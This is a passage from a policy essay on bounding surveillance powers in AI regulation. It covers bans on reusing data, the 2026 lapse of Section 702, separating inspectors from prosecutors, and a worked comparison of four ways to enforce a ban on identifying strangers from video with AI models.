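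A closed list of offences would have made the spread more visible, because someone would have had to amend the list, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the spread. When Congress regulated police wiretaps in 1968, it listed the crimes that could justify one, and it has lengthened the list many times since. Each addition needed a vote, whereas an official can reinterpret "intelligence" or "safety" without one.

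Germany has an unusually strict ban on reusing motorway toll data. It charges lorries for driving on its motorways and records where they go. The toll law forbids any other use of these records and even stops the police from seizing them under other laws. Between 2008 and 2013, a lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at other vehicles, and police leaders wanted access to the toll data. The ban stayed in place, and investigators eventually found the man by setting up their own number-plate readers.

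Ministers in Singapore said during the pandemic that the state would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could demand the data under the general law on criminal procedure, and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. The German ban worked better because it was a statute that explicitly overrode other laws. An AI law would need the same wording, since most countries have some general power to demand evidence.

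When an agency uses data for a purpose the law forbids, a court can enforce the ban afterwards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Lithuania couldn't use phone data stored for fighting serious crime to discipline a prosecutor suspected of leaking information. But a legislature can suspend such a ban in an emergency. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of the US census, and the Census Bureau gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans, including names and addresses in at least one case.

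Deleting the data is safer, because a later government can't reuse what no longer exists. At any moment, a company that erases its logs after 30 days holds about a sixtieth as much of a person's history as one that keeps them for five years. The law also has to protect the deletion period from other laws. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence. The order lasted until September.

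### Expiry dates and what outlives them

The renewal of a surveillance power is an opportunity to expand it as well as to limit it. Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that it would have to reconsider the power every few years, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026), the 2024 renewal contained 56 changes, many of them meant to restrain the FBI. It also widened the range of companies that must help with the surveillance, reportedly to cover data centres.

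In 2026 Section 702's expiry date finally had some effect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Republican leaders failed to get a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one, so in April Congress extended the law for less than two weeks. The House then passed a second, 45-day extension by 261 votes to 111. In June it rejected another by 198 to 218, partly because Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of an acting intelligence director, and Section 702 expired on 12 June.

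The surveillance continued because a special court had approved the programme for a year in March, and the law lets collection go on until that approval ends on 17 March 2027, about nine months after the expiry date. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) explains that companies must still hand over messages or risk a fine of $250,000 a day. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected, according to Banner & Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

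Such an overlap avoids a sudden stop to a programme that, officials say, contributes to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. A sudden stop could also interrupt an investigation. But an expiry date puts much less pressure on an agency that can get a year's approval shortly before its power expires. An AI law could avoid this by ending all approvals when the power ends, or by allowing only a few weeks to wind them up.

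The lapse has given critics some bargaining power. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden as saying he had never felt so close to real reform. Other legislators wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met. Senator Mark Warner thought they could do so only by attaching it to a larger bill. Reform groups objected that members would then have to choose between, say, the defence budget and privacy, without a separate vote on requiring warrants. As of 20 November, Congress had not renewed the law.

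Some powers do expire for good. The part of the Patriot Act that the government once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk lapsed in March 2020. Congress did not revive it, although agencies could keep using it in investigations that had already begun. The 1994 assault weapons ban also expired on schedule, in 2004.

The gun ban shows the risk of putting an expiration date on a ban. If a ban on an AI use is set to expire, companies have a reason to wait it out, and people lose a protection when it ends. A legislature can instead put the date only on the inspectors' special powers. When those powers expire, the ban remains and victims can still sue. The legislature can then decide whether enforcement needed the powers.

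### Who approves, who prosecutes and who counts

An inspector who can also prosecute has a reason to use inspections to look for other crimes. The officers who visited Burger's junkyard belonged to a police car-crime unit, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that an inspection could also uncover crimes. Whether a search is lawful can depend on how the government uses the information. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that an Illinois city was conducting a search when it collected households' electricity readings every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city wasn't collecting the readings to prosecute anyone.

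In a 2021 case about Estonian phone records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a public prosecutor could not approve access to the data, because the prosecutor was directing the investigation and might later bring the charges. An AI inspectorate could keep what it sees confidential and refer only violations of the AI law to prosecutors. It would probably need an exception for immediate danger to someone's life, and that exception would have to be narrow.

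Separation is also easy to blame after a disaster. In the 1990s American officials kept intelligence agents and criminal investigators apart, so that police couldn't use spying powers to avoid ordinary warrants. After the attacks of September 2001 many people partly blamed this "wall" for the failure to stop them, and Congress and the courts largely removed it. A similar rule for AI inspectors might not survive the first serious attack that used AI.

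Requiring a judge's approval delays a search, but it also leaves a written record that can be checked later. Judges can still approve bad requests. The FBI got court orders to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, with applications that contained 17 significant errors and omissions. But Locke Step argues that an inspector general could count those errors only because agents had sworn to a written application, whereas a search of the Section 702 database leaves just a log entry. That seems right, and it is a reason to require a written justification even for searches that don't need a judge's approval.

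Published statistics give outsiders only a partial check on an enforcer. By the government's own count, the FBI's searches for Americans in the Section 702 data fell from roughly 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, after the bureau changed its software and rules. Outsiders know about the scale and the decline only because the figures were published. Yet CyberScoop reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the figures show, since a total doesn't reveal how many searches were justified. To find that out, someone independent has to examine a sample of the searches. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was one body that did this, but it lost its quorum in January 2025 when the Trump administration removed its three Democratic members.

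Foreign governments can supply a check that domestic politics doesn't. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending Europeans' data to American companies, partly because of Section 702. To get a new arrangement, the United States agreed to limits on its surveillance and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. But it did so by executive order, which a president can revoke.

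Scher suggests that under an AI treaty, an international judge should approve search warrants, and the country under inspection must consent to the judge's appointment. A researcher's own government could also oversee any interview with foreign inspectors. Like the vetoes in the MIRI draft, these rules would protect countries better than they protect researchers, because the researcher's government would help choose the judge and could sit in on the interview.

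### One ban enforced in four ways

A hypothetical country forbids people to use general-purpose models to identify strangers from video. Users send hosted models 10 million requests with video every day, and 1,000 of those requests, or one in 10,000, break the ban. The legislature considers four ways to enforce the ban.

The first option is to have companies send the state a log of every video request, with the user's name. The state would receive 3.65 billion records a year, of which 365,000 would concern violations. It would also learn who had uploaded videos of protests, religious services and their own children. American courts would probably require warrants for this, and European courts would probably find it disproportionate.

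The second is an attested filter, which refuses forbidden requests, reports nothing, and runs in software that outsiders can verify. Suppose it stops 90 percent of violations and wrongly refuses one lawful request in a thousand. Each day it would stop 900 violations and about 10,000 lawful requests, or about 11 lawful requests for every violation. It would also have trouble applying the word "stranger", because a model can't determine whether the person in the video is the user's cousin or has agreed to be identified. The filter would have to rely on the user's claim or refuse to name anyone.

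The third option, private suits, needs no monitoring, but the person in the video rarely finds out. If one victim in a hundred found out, there would be ten possible cases a day. Winning may not bring much money. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a $50 million settlement with Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photos from the internet to build a face recognition database. Clearview could not easily pay in cash, so the settlement gave the victims a stake in the company's value, and they now gain if it does well.

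The last option is for independent auditors to read a random sample of 50,000 answered requests each month and report only the number of violations. Each request would have a 1 in 6,000 chance of being in the sample. At the original rate of violations, the auditors would expect to find five a month, so they could estimate roughly how common violations are but would catch almost no violators.

| Method | What the state learns | Who can change the rule | What it misses | How someone could abuse it |
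|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs sent to the state | Who uploaded which video, and what they asked | Officials, who can search old logs for new purposes | Models that people run themselves | Finding out who filmed or attended a protest |
| Attested filter | That the filter is running | Whoever approves the filter's updates | 100 violations a day, and models that people run themselves | Adding a refusal to discuss videos of police violence |
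| Private suits | What comes out in court | The legislature, and judges who interpret the law | Victims who never find out, and violators with no money | A violent police officer sues a reporter who identified him |
| Sampled audits | The number of violations in the sample | The legislature, or whoever sets the auditors' instructions | Nearly every individual violator | Officials press auditors to hand over users' names |

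The filter and the audits work better together. With a working filter, 100 violations a day get through, and the auditors would expect to find one every two months. If the filter stopped working, they would expect to find five a month. If they raised the alarm whenever they found three or more in a month, they would notice a broken filter within a month about 88 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in about 1.4 percent of months. The state would learn whether the filter works without receiving anyone's prompts.

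The statute itself would still need to define the forbidden request, so that officials can't add topics through a software update. It should also make auditors delete their samples after a fixed period, bar prosecutors from demanding those samples, and require companies to publish how many lawful requests the filter refuses. People who discover a violation could still be allowed to sue, with an exception for journalism.

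The ban should also apply to the police. Curl and Rozenshtein report that American police had made nearly a million searches with Clearview's facial recognition software by 2023, so exempting them would leave out one of the largest users of this technology. Machines that start a face search only with a judge's signature could make the police comply.

The filter and the audits would miss someone who uses a downloaded model at home to identify strangers, but once a victim complained, the police could get a warrant to search that one computer.
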